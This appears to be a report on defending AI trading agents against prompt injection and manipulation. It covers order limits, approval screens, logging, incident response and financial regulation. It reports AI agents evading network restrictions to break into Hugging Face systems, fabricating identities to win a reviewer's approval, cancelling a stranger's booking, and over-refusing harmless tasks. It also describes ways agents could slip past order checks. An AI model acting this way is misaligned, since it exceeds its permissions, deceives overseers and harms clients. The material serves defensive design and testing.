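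The reading model can also write a summary of the note for the manager, as long as the summary goes only to the manager's screen. The summary may contain the broker's whole argument, or an attacker's version of it, and is not subject to type or range checks. The design keeps the note from choosing the agent's actions, but it does much less to protect the manager's judgement of whether the company is worth buying.

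### Stricter systems or better models

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. They want the software around an agent to check what the agent asks to do, as an operating system does with programs. They propose separating instructions from data, limiting each agent to what its task requires, and tracking where information goes. After studying 11 real attacks on AI products, they conclude that these measures would have prevented many of them.

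They argue against relying on the model for two reasons. A request in ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user has authorised will sometimes decide wrongly. A model's behaviour can also change with small changes in its input, which an attacker can search for. A written rule can be inspected before anyone attacks it. If the rest of the system stays the same, tightening the rule can't permit an action that it used to block, whereas developers who retrain a model have to test it again.

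One argument for better models is that CaMeL can make an agent less useful without making it measurably safer. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and adding CaMeL made it complete fewer ordinary tasks on the same benchmark. A better model can also catch problems that rules miss because detecting them requires understanding the text. Software that checks a price range can't detect that a $75 target contradicts the gloomy paragraph above it, and a label can't show that a payment request looks odd.

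Rules are also hard to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to turn a request in ordinary language into a precise rule, and that using a language model to do it brings back the original weakness. With labels, the software usually has to assume that every source a model reads affected its answer, so after a few steps almost everything carries the strictest label and the agent can do very little.

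An asset manager has an easier version of this problem than the maker of a general assistant. An order has a few well-defined fields, such as the fund, the share, the direction, the quantity and the price, and firms already write compliance rules about them. A rule such as "Don't share anything sensitive" is much harder to define. The case for fixed plans and strict rules is therefore stronger for an agent that stages orders than for one that explores an open question, such as which suppliers a new tariff would hurt.

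Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around any system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in tests with some safeguards off, got past network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sent internet requests through a shared service meant for fetching software packages. The researchers respond that the restrictions were incomplete, since they covered direct connections but not the service. That diagnosis is fair, but it does little to help a firm find every such service in its own network, a problem that the Copilot leaks also exposed.

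The two approaches work well together because each covers some of the other's failures. A more resistant reading model returns the correct target price more often, and when it fails, the fixed plan prevents it from sending an email. A more capable planning model writes programs that need fewer corrections, which is probably why CaMeL hindered the strongest models less. However, resistance can also lead a model to refuse harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 often did so in their test, perhaps because the benchmark resembled an attack. A trading agent with the same tendency might refuse to act on a genuine notice from the custodian on the day action is due.

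## Order limits, human approval and trading halts outside the model

In the research-note example, a limit of $20 million a day in the OMS would have blocked the $40 million order that resulted from the false target price, even if the OMS could not detect that the price was false or that an AI agent had staged the order. This is a hard limit, meaning that ordinary software enforces it and nothing the model writes can change it.

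### What the order system can check

| Check | Example rule | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted list | No trades in companies about which the firm has inside information | Any other share |
| Fund rules | No more than 5% of the fund in one company | A 4% stake that nobody wanted |
| Order size | No order larger than the stock's average daily trading | Several smaller orders |
| Daily total | No more than $20 million a day from the agent | Small orders over many days |
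| Price band | No price more than 1% worse than the market | A bad investment at a fair price |
| Duplicate check | One order for each instruction | A second instruction with the same content |
| Halt | No new agent orders after a set loss or price fall | Orders that the broker has already filled |

These checks need data that the agent can't alter. A fund rule that used the false positions from the TradeTrap tests would have approved every sale. Prices should also come from a feed that the agent's tools can't write to.

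The daily total should include an order as soon as it leaves the firm. Otherwise an agent could send five $20 million orders before the first one fills and counts toward the limit. The total should also add purchases and sales together. If a sale cancelled out a purchase, the agent could trade the same $20 million back and forth all day without reaching the limit, and lose a little money each time.

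A trading halt has to work even when the model is slow, broken or under an attacker's control. Software outside the model can freeze the agent's orders when a preset condition occurs or somebody presses a button, then cancel any orders the broker hasn't filled. To do this without stopping everyone's trading, the order management system has to identify which orders came from the agent.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, separates hard blocks from soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can dismiss. A block that the trading desk can override doesn't count as hard, and a trader shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. An AI agent that operates a trader's screen may be able to dismiss a soft block by clicking on it.

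### The manager, the broker and the exchange

The asset manager has the fund's rules and the portfolio manager's targets, but brokers and exchanges don't. A broker sees only the orders the fund sends to it. If three brokers each accept up to $50 million a day from the fund, an agent can trade $150 million a day without exceeding any broker's limit. An exchange can reject a price far from the market, but it can't tell that the fund wanted shares in the engineering company rather than a small company chosen by an attacker.

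In the United States, the main legal duty to check orders before they reach the market falls on the broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let clients trade through their connection. Their controls must, among other things, block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

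*Market Access*, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, says the rule protects the broker's finances, other market participants, and the integrity and stability of the markets. It does not mention a client's investment results. A broker's credit limit may therefore let through a $200 million share order that the fund's manager never wanted, if the broker is satisfied that the fund can pay.

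An asset manager also can't take over the broker's duty. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff let a broker hand specific regulatory controls to a client only if the client is a broker-dealer and meets further conditions.

EU law can apply directly to the asset manager. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade algorithmically and firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market. Before using an algorithm, an investment firm must set limits on its orders and positions. During trading, the firm must check each order's price, value and volume and cap the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders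 immediately.

A firm can't avoid these duties by having a trader approve each order. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if software determines any feature of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person authorises the order. Using an agent only to point out opportunities doesn't count, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic. The example fund's agent fills in the quantity, so on ESMA's reading an EU investment firm using it would be trading algorithmically. ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but national supervisors are likely to follow it.

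Some fund managers are not investment firms under EU law. ESMA notes that the algorithmic trading rules still apply to certain exempt firms if they are members of an exchange. In other cases, the firm that executes the orders or provides the access must comply. An access provider must run checks separate from the client's, and only the provider may change the settings of its checks.

*Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, also requires trading venues to block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes. A limit that suits everyone trading on an exchange will be far too loose for one fund's agent, so the asset manager has to set a tighter one.

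### The most the example fund can lose in a day

Suppose the OMS lets the agent trade at most $20 million a day, measured at market prices, and rejects any price more than 1% worse than the market. With a daily cap C and a price band b, the fund's immediate loss from paying bad prices is at most

L = C × b = $20 million × 0.01 = $200,000

or 0.02% of the $1 billion fund. This holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

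The price band doesn't protect the fund from price changes after a trade. If the agent buys $20 million of shares and they later fall 10%, the fund loses $2 million, or 0.2% of its value. If the company fails, the fund loses all $20 million. Losses are capped at that amount only if the agent can't borrow, sell short or use derivatives, since the loss on a short position has no fixed limit.

A 1% band also reduces what an attacker can earn, because the fund stops buying once the price has risen 1%. The attacker in the earlier example, who held $1 million of a small company's shares, would gain at most about $10,000 that day instead of $50,000.

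A price band works only if it is measured from a price recorded before the agent began buying. If it is measured from the latest price, each purchase raises the limit for the next one, and after five steps of 1% the price is 5.1% higher. RTS 6 requires price limits both for each order and over a period of time.

The engineering purchase uses the entire $20 million cap, so the agent can't stage any other orders that day. A saboteur could also use up the cap with a false order to delay a real one. The trader therefore needs a separate limit for orders entered by hand.

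### Small orders over many days

A daily cap resets every morning. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to buy $1 million of unwanted shares a day for 60 trading days, about three months. These purchases use only 5% of the cap each day, but the fund ends up with $60 million of the shares, or 6% of its value. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the fund $6 million, three times the loss from the same fall after one day of buying at the full cap.

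A single malicious email would rarely achieve this, but a false note in the agent's memory might, because the agent could use it every day. The 5% limit on one company would stop the purchases after 50 days, but an attacker who spread them over three companies would stay under the limit, with only 2% of the fund in each.

A second cap over a longer period, such as $10 million in any 20 trading days for companies the manager hasn't named, would stop this attack on the tenth day, after $10 million of purchases. A better restriction is that every order must have a target set by the manager, and all orders for that company count towards the target. The agent then can't buy more in total by splitting the purchase. ESMA similarly expects firms to apply size limits to both the original order and the pieces, and to check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original.

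Caps on individual funds can also add up to a large exposure across a firm. If each of 20 funds has a $20 million daily cap and the same poisoned report reaches all their agents, the firm could buy $400 million of one company's shares in a day. The firm therefore also needs a cap on its total trading and a cap on trading in each company's shares, both applied across all its funds.

### What the approver sees

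Requiring a trader to release each staged order protects the example fund only if the trader can recognise a bad order. If the trader reads only the agent's summary, that summary may repeat the attacker's argument in the agent's usual tone.

The agent can also invent evidence. A commentary in SC Media describes safety tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and fabricated online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The tests caused no real harm, but they show that an approver can't rely on an agent to give honest evidence about its own request.

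Approvers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough checking, and to approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. If the trader receives 40 staged orders a day, about 10,000 a year, and one of that year's orders is false, releasing every order unread gives the right result 9,999 times. The trader will learn from this that reading them is a waste of time.

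An error at Citigroup shows that a long list of warnings can fail to stop a trader. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created a $444 billion basket. According to the FCA (2024), the system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, and a second pop-up then asked for final confirmation.

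Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, mostly through two hard blocks. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares, as the FCA reported when it fined the firm £27.8 million. The system had no hard block on an order's total value. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* concludes that such a block would have stopped the whole basket.

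No AI was involved and the trader was checking their own order, so the case is better evidence about warnings than about trust in AI agents. A single failure can't show how often approvers miss a bad order, but it does show that one simple limit can be more effective than hundreds of warnings.

A better approval screen would take its facts from the systems that hold them. Suppose an attacker has planted text that leads the agent to stage a $4 million purchase of the small company's shares. The order is less than a day's trading in the stock, so it passes the size check.

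| | Agent's summary | Data from source systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested it | The portfolio manager | No instruction from the manager |
| Company | A promising industrial supplier | The fund has never owned its shares |
| Size | A modest new position | $4 million, or 80% of an average day's trading |
| Reason | A broker upgrade this morning | No upgrade in the licensed data feed |
| Source | Recent research | One outside PDF, opened two minutes before the agent staged the order |
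| Limits | All passed | All passed, using 20% of the daily cap |

The trader has little reason to reject the order in the middle column but several reasons to question the one in the right-hand column. Ordinary software should fill in the right-hand column and show it first, with the agent's text below, clearly labelled.

The portfolio manager is better placed to approve the investment itself than the trader, whose expertise is in buying the shares cheaply, because the manager knows whether the purchase was intended. For an order without an existing target, the manager should confirm the company and the amount through a separate login.

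ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Retyping could also make a trader notice an unfamiliar company, but it would quickly become a habit if every order required it. A firm can reserve it for unusual orders. It can also test its approvers by occasionally staging a false order that the OMS will block even if someone releases it. The share of false orders they reject directly measures how much protection the approval step provides.

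### Fifteen academic designs and a simulated crash

One firm's limits protect its own funds, but many agents that react alike can move the market. Wang and Saxena, who ran the earlier tests of false news, studied this risk in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026). They first examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, chosen from 127 candidate papers. None of the 15 described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

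Seven of the designs had released code, and none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. A stop-loss sells a position once its loss reaches a set level. The QuantAgent paper described a risk agent and a stop-loss that the design's released code didn't contain. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the code audit. It had seen the researchers' ratings, which may have influenced its findings, but a separate text search confirmed that none of the seven programs could send an order to a broker.

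Wang and Saxena then gave three current models a position of 300 shares and a series of market conditions, with and without false news. One headline was an invented, unsourced report that the company was under SEC investigation. The others copied real hoaxes, including a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model decided to sell.

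| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet (2013) | Below 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon explosion (2023) | Below 4% | 99% | 90% |

Models that sold nearly always sold the whole position. Luna usually held after the Associated Press and Pentagon reports because the reports needed confirmation, but it sold every time on the Emulex release. Gemini's result for the Associated Press tweet comes from a version that replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and usually identified the hoax. It seems to have remembered the event rather than judged the claim, and remembering past events wouldn't help against a new hoax.

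Wang and Saxena simulated a market with up to 800 agents that sold or bought as often as the models had. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 apiece and made a decision every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents, a popular academic design, takes to make one. The other participants included value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price fell below $100.

These numbers explain why the speed of selling matters. A steady sale of s shares a second lowers the price until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells, which happens at a discount of

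d = s / 80 dollars

One large seller of 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the formula gives a fall of $2.50; the simulated fall was 2.6%. If 400 agents sell the same 120,000 shares within four minutes, they sell 500 a second and the formula gives a fall of $6.25. After the SEC headline, the simulated price fell by 9.6% on average. This fall was probably larger than the formula's result because the agents' orders arrive in bunches and each sale moves the price further as the market becomes more volatile.

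The headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs when 100 agents followed DeepSeek's decisions, in 92% when 200 did, and in every run when 300 or more did. Wang and Saxena also tested the large seller and a sudden crash like the one in American markets in 2010, both shocks that needed no attacker. The table shows the average largest fall for each.

| DeepSeek's decisions | Fake headline | Large seller | Sudden crash |
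|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits outside the model | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause in the third row is Limit Up-Limit Down, which American exchanges apply to large stocks. In the simulation, the price couldn't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading paused if it stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause didn't start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the average fell along with the price. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, for example, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96. The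 price is still just inside the limit, whereas a sudden drop to $92 would have started a pause.

The automatic halt froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds, so most of their sales never reached the market. The hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped the agent from trading after it lost 3%. These limits worked well against the two price shocks, where agents sold because they were already losing money, but less well against the headline, because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

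The limits stopped an agent from trading but didn't make it sell, and that difference was important. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a stop-loss at the same 3% level, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own loss limits, and those agents sold too.

The halt's drawback was that it also stopped trading when there was no shock, on average 0.6 times an hour for 400 agents using DeepSeek's decisions and 2.4 times with Gemini's. Because a halt could trap investors when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena also tested a real 8% fall in the company's value. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held their shares.

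With a mixture of all three models, 400 agents still crashed the market after the headline in every run. Varying the agents' timing helped more. When each agent followed its own schedule of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%.

The simulated agents resemble retail accounts more than pension funds. All 400 together held $12 million of shares, less than the example fund's single $20 million order, but could sell at about $50,000 a second. If the fund sells $20 million over two trading days, it sells about $430 a second. More than 100 such funds would have to sell the same stock at once to match the agents' rate. Institutional firms therefore protect the market by splitting their orders, as long as an agent can't tell the execution system to sell everything immediately.

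### How an agent's orders could bypass the checks

Asset managers may not have the same gaps as the academic code. None of the seven programs could send an order, so anyone using one to trade would have to add a connection for sending orders, and could add limits at the same time. An institutional order management system already checks orders against a fund's rules, but those checks cover an agent's orders only if the orders go through that system.

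Order limits may not stop an AI agent if the order management system enforces them only on the trader's screen. The SC Media commentary warns of order limits that are "UI suggestions rather than server-side rejections". In its example, a man in Melbourne asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled someone else's. A trading API could have the same fault if its developers assumed that every request would come from their own interface.

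An agent connected directly to the execution management system, or to a broker's API, may bypass the order management system. The broker will still run its own checks, but it doesn't know the fund's rules. An agent that can edit the restricted list or change the limits can remove a check before it places the order. An agent could also use a firm's exceptions for urgent trades to get around the checks. RTS 6 allows a blocked order to go ahead only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

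A firm can test all this in a practice environment without involving the model. Through every connection the agent could use, it should send:

- an order for a share on the restricted list
- a purchase of $21 million, first as one order and then as 21 orders of $1 million
- an order priced 2% above the market
- the same order twice, with the same instruction number
- a request to raise the agent's own daily limit

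The OMS should accept the first 20 of the $1 million orders and refuse the rest. If a connection accepts an order that the trader's screen would reject, the firm should close that connection until the vendor fixes it. The firm should repeat the tests after each software update. It should also trigger the halt while the agent is staging an order, to check that the agent stops and the trader can still trade by hand.

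## Monitoring, incident response and regulatory duties

Suppose a planted document leads the agent to stage a $4 million purchase of a small company's shares, and the trader releases the order. The order passed every limit and a person approved it, so nothing in the OMS marks it as an attack. If the firm later becomes suspicious, it will need to trace the purchase back to the document, which it can do only if its software saved the right records at the time.

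### The record behind one order

| Record | What to save | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who gave the agent its task, for which fund and with which permissions | Whether anyone asked for this purchase |
| Agent and model | The agent's own login, the exact model version, its prompt and settings | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Documents | The original file and the text the model received, with source and time | Whether the text contained a sentence missing from the visible page |
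| Data returned | Positions, prices and memory notes as the agent received them | Whether a false holding or an old note affected the order |
| Tool calls | Every call with its values, including refused calls | What else the agent tried to do |
| Checks | Each rule, the data it used and the result | Whether somebody had changed a limit |
| Approval | Who released the order, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the trader could have spotted the problem |
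| FIX messages | The order, the broker's execution reports and any cancellation | What the fund bought and when |

Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance for American brokers, covers the model-related items on this list. It mentions logs of prompts and outputs, records of which model version was used when, and regular human review.

The agent's software, the OMS and the EMS usually number their records separately. A FIX order carries an identifier chosen by the sender, ClOrdID, which the firm can store with the agent's session. If the EMS splits the order, it has to record which new identifiers belong to the original. An investigator can then trace a broker's fill back through the agent's session to the document.

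The agent must not be able to edit the log. Software can also make tampering visible by storing a short code with each entry eₙ, calculated from that entry and the previous code:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a function whose output changes completely if any character of its input changes. Someone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later code to hide the change, and the firm can detect this by keeping a copy of the latest code in another system.

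The agent's log will contain positions, pending orders and emails, so it needs as much protection as the systems it describes. It will also contain any instructions an attacker has planted in the text the agent read. If the firm asks an AI assistant to summarise the log, those instructions reach a second model, so that model shouldn't have access to any tools.

### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

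If the manager asks the agent why it staged the purchase, the agent will probably give a sensible explanation based on the company's prospects. That explanation may omit the planted sentence or repeat the attacker's reasons. Coding agents in tests by Choi and colleagues similarly repeated a forged attribution.

A better test is to rerun the task in a practice environment with the saved inputs. If the agent stages the purchase in 18 of 20 runs with the document and in none of 20 without it, the document almost certainly caused the order. An honest broker's upgrade could have the same effect, so the investigator can then remove only the hidden sentence and run the task again. If the purchases stop, that sentence was responsible. The firm should run these tests soon, because the model's provider may withdraw the version that made the decision.

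### Signals worth watching

| Signal | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent writes to a new recipient | A client has a new employee |
| The agent reads 400 positions for a task about one | The manager added a question |
| An order follows one outside document that no other source supports | The broker published first |
| The agent tries to call a tool outside its task | The model made a mistake |
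| The agent saves a note about limits or approvals | The firm changed its rules |

Each signal can have innocent causes, so false alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the agent stages 10,000 orders a year, one of them manipulated, and a detector flags 90% of manipulated orders but also 1% of legitimate ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a year, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine.

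Requiring two signals would cut false alarms to about one a year if the signals were independent. They often aren't, because a legitimate broker's note about a company new to the fund can trigger several at once. The firm can still use combinations of signals to decide which alarms someone should check immediately.

Manipulated trades are hard to detect from investment results. If the small company's shares typically move 3% a day, they typically move about 13% over 20 trading days (3% × √20). Assuming normally distributed returns and no trend, they have about a 35% chance of falling at least 5% in that time without any attack. The file will also contain a plausible argument for the purchase, as it would for any investment that went wrong.

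Waiting for a pattern of losses to reveal manipulation takes too long. In the earlier example, the fund lost 2.5% of the purchase when the price fell back. Against ordinary movements of 13.4%, it would take about 115 such trades for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for separating an effect from chance. A manipulated trade can also make money. Reviewers should therefore examine how orders began, including profitable ones.

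### Testing before and after launch

Before launch, a firm can connect a copy of the agent to a practice OMS and let testers plant attacks in every channel it reads. They should count the orders it stages and the data it sends out, as well as reading its answers. If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 failed attacks give an upper limit of about 1%. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so testers should be free to adapt their attacks.

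A separate test extends the order-limit checks described earlier to all the agent's tools. A short script replaces the model and makes the most damaging tool calls it can, to measure the harm an attacker with full control could do.

After launch, the firm should repeat both tests whenever the model, prompt or tools change. It can also send a harmless test document through the live research mailbox and time how long staff take to notice and halt the agent. A laboratory test can't measure that delay, which partly determines how much the broker buys before anyone intervenes.

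### The response at the example fund

On Tuesday morning, the trader releases the order for 500,000 shares at $8. At 2 p.m., an analyst reviewing alerts sees that the order followed one outside PDF and that the licensed data feed doesn't show the upgrade the PDF describes. By then, the broker has bought 250,000 shares.

The analyst presses the halt button before trying to prove that an attack occurred. A needless halt means an afternoon of manual work for the fund, whereas waiting could leave it with more unwanted shares. Some firms may have no such button. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked ways to shut down AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

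The security team then copies the logs and the agent's memory, so that later steps don't destroy evidence. It revokes the agent's access tokens, refresh tokens and stored keys. It also changes any passwords that appeared in email the agent could read.

The trader has to cancel the open order separately by sending the broker a cancel request through FIX, and the order stays live until the broker confirms. The broker buys another 10,000 shares before confirming, so the fund owns 260,000. The trader also cancels the agent's other staged orders, and the manager re-enters by hand any that the fund still wants.

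Operations staff now compare the OMS with the broker's and custodian's records, using connections that the agent never had. The figures should satisfy

OMS position = settled shares at the custodian + net purchases awaiting settlement

The custodian normally shows none of the small company's shares until Tuesday's purchase settles on Wednesday. But if the broker reports 260,000 shares and the OMS shows 250,000, staff have to find the missing execution report before anyone calculates another order.

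The firm runs 20 funds, so the security team searches for other agents that read the PDF. It also searches for the planted sentence, because a search for the exact file will miss copies that someone re-saved. The team collects the summaries and memory notes that agents wrote after reading the PDF, and warns the managers who received them. The broker also needs to know, because it may have sent the file to other clients.

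The team deletes the agent's notes that draw on the PDF. If the notes don't list their sources, the team restores the agent's memory from a copy made before it opened the file. The agent first returns with read-only access and regains its order tool only after passing a test with the same document.

The manager still has to decide what to do with $2.08 million of shares. The manager should use research that doesn't come from the agent to judge whether the fund would buy the shares today, regardless of what it paid for them. If not, the fund can sell them in just over four days at a tenth of the stock's usual $5 million daily volume. The firm's lawyers should approve the sale first, because the firm may now have inside information that somebody is manipulating the price. They also have to decide whether the firm owes the fund compensation.

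### FIX tags for machine involvement

FIX messages already carry some evidence of how software handled an order. The FIX Trading Community, the industry group that maintains the standard, is working on fields and practices for AI.

| Tag or standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 29, 30 and 851 | The broker's role, the market, and whether the trade added or removed available orders | Widely used |
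| 1028 | Whether someone entered the order manually | Required for most FIX orders on the energy exchange ICE Endex |
| 3012, 3097 and 3098 | The algorithm behind an execution, its certificate and its trial settings | Published standard |
| Testing and certification practices | An algorithm's test settings, results and approval | Published recommendations |
| AI audit, agent intent and agent roles | What an agent did and was meant to do | Planned |
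| Standards for agentic workflows | How firms connect agents to trading | In development |

According to Global Trading's *FIX targets 'machine-usable' execution tags for AI agents*, brokers widely adopted FIX tags 29, 30 and 851 only after asset managers refused to send orders to brokers that omitted these tags. None of the three identifies an AI agent. ICE's *TAG 1028 Endex FAQ* counts any order generated by a computer system as automated, so the yes-or-no tag can't distinguish an AI agent from a fixed program.

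The algorithm fields in FIX Trading Community's *Algorithmic Trading & AI* are more specific, but they appear on the broker's execution report, so for the example order they would identify the algorithm that bought the shares, not the agent that chose them. The fields have been published, but that doesn't show how many firms use them.

FIX Trading Community's *Trading & Data FIX Initiatives, March 2026* (2026) reports that its AI group had turned to agentic workflows. A-Team Insight's *FIX Trading Community Introduces New Recommended Practices for Algorithm Testing and Certification* reports that the organisation has since published its testing practices and invited members to help shape standards for those workflows.

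A tag stating the intent behind an agent's order would need careful design. If the model fills in the tag, a manipulated order will carry the attacker's explanation. Sending the tag to the broker may also reveal more about the fund's plans than the order does. The manager could instead keep the intent in its own log and send the broker only an identifier for the agent.

### Rules, guidance and proposals

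Most of the duties that apply to an agent's order come from general rules on supervision, records and technology.

| Text | Status | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 206(4)-7 and 204-2 | Binding | Asset managers registered with the SEC |
| Regulation S-P | Binding | Registered managers, funds and brokers, which must oversee their suppliers |
| FINRA Rules 3110 and 4530 | Binding | Brokers |
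| FINRA's annual oversight report | Guidance | Brokers |
| SEC examination priorities | Staff statement | Firms the SEC examines; creates no new duties |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding | Most EU fund managers and investment firms; critical technology suppliers under direct oversight |
| FCA guidance on AI | Guidance on existing duties | British financial firms |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Proposal in the consultation that ended in early 2026 | Financial firms in Singapore |

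SEC Rule 206(4)-7 requires an American manager to adopt written compliance policies and review them every year. Rule 204-2 requires a record of each order, including who at the firm recommended the trade and who placed it. The firm generally has to keep this record for five years. Rule 204-2 doesn't mention prompts or model versions, so a firm could comply by naming the manager and trader but still be unable to explain why its agent proposed the order.

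Regulation S-P requires a firm to have a plan for responding to the theft of customer information. The firm generally has 30 days to notify affected customers, and must ensure that suppliers report breaches to it within 72 hours. The regulation protects individuals who use financial services for personal purposes, so it doesn't cover a pension fund's holdings or the engineering order. The leak most useful to a rival trader may therefore require no notice under the regulation, though the client's contract may still require one.

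The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) states that staff documents like it have no legal force, but firms use them to prepare for examinations. The SEC (2026) announced its 2027 priorities on 23 October. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will check whether firms' controls match what they tell investors about AI. A manager that promises human approval of every trade would fail that check if its OMS released the agent's small orders automatically.

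Brokers have separate duties. According to National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*, Rule 3110 requires a broker to investigate the cause and extent of material problems, including any harm to customers, and Rule 4530 can require a report to FINRA. If the fund's order exposes a fault at the broker, both firms may have to investigate.

American regulators have said little about how managers should meet these duties when they use agents. The *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) from FSOC, a council of financial regulators, records that some participants at a March roundtable wanted updated expectations for human involvement with agents and for outside suppliers. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew proposed rules on managers' outsourcing and cybersecurity, leaving those subjects largely to general duties and Regulation S-P.

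EU rules are more detailed. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to test their systems, record technology incidents and report major ones to their national regulator. Firms must submit the first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. One manipulated $4 million purchase may not qualify as major, but the same attack across 20 funds might. DORA also sets terms for contracts with technology suppliers and leaves the financial firm fully responsible for its own compliance.

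In Britain, the FCA's new guidance explains how existing duties apply to AI and gives examples of good and poor practice, according to Dechert (2026). It covers retail customers, governance and operational resilience, and doesn't prescribe particular controls. Singapore's regulator, MAS, has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm.

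Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* describes a supervisory toolkit from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. The toolkit groups systems into those that act only after approval, those that act unless someone objects, and those that act without human involvement. The example fund's agent needs approval for its orders, but an automatic release rule would move it into the third group.

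### The manager, the vendor and the model provider

A client who loses money will first hold the asset manager responsible, because the manager owes the client a duty and chose the agent. SEC Chairman Atkins, giving his own view in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, argues that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, similarly says that AI doesn't change brokers' supervisory duties, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

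That principle is harder to apply when a retail customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account. In a letter to Atkins on 23 June, Foster, Sherman and other House Democrats asked 13 questions about this arrangement, including whether the SEC had required order limits or transaction logs, whether it had assessed prompt injection, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties (Foster and Sherman, 2026). *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) names eight members who supported the letter.

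The members requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August, though the SEC may have replied privately. The post notes that Atkins's principle doesn't settle who "deployed" a tool when the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the agent and the customer connects them. Robinhood's disclosures put the risk of the agent's trades on the customer, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*.

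An asset manager can't avoid responsibility to its clients simply by calling the agent a supplier's product, but it can use contracts to recover some losses from suppliers. The platform vendor should answer for faults in its permission checks, logs and halt function. The model provider controls the model's training and updates, but the manager may have no contract with the provider if the vendor supplies the model. The manager remains responsible for the permissions it grants, the limits it sets and the people who approve orders.

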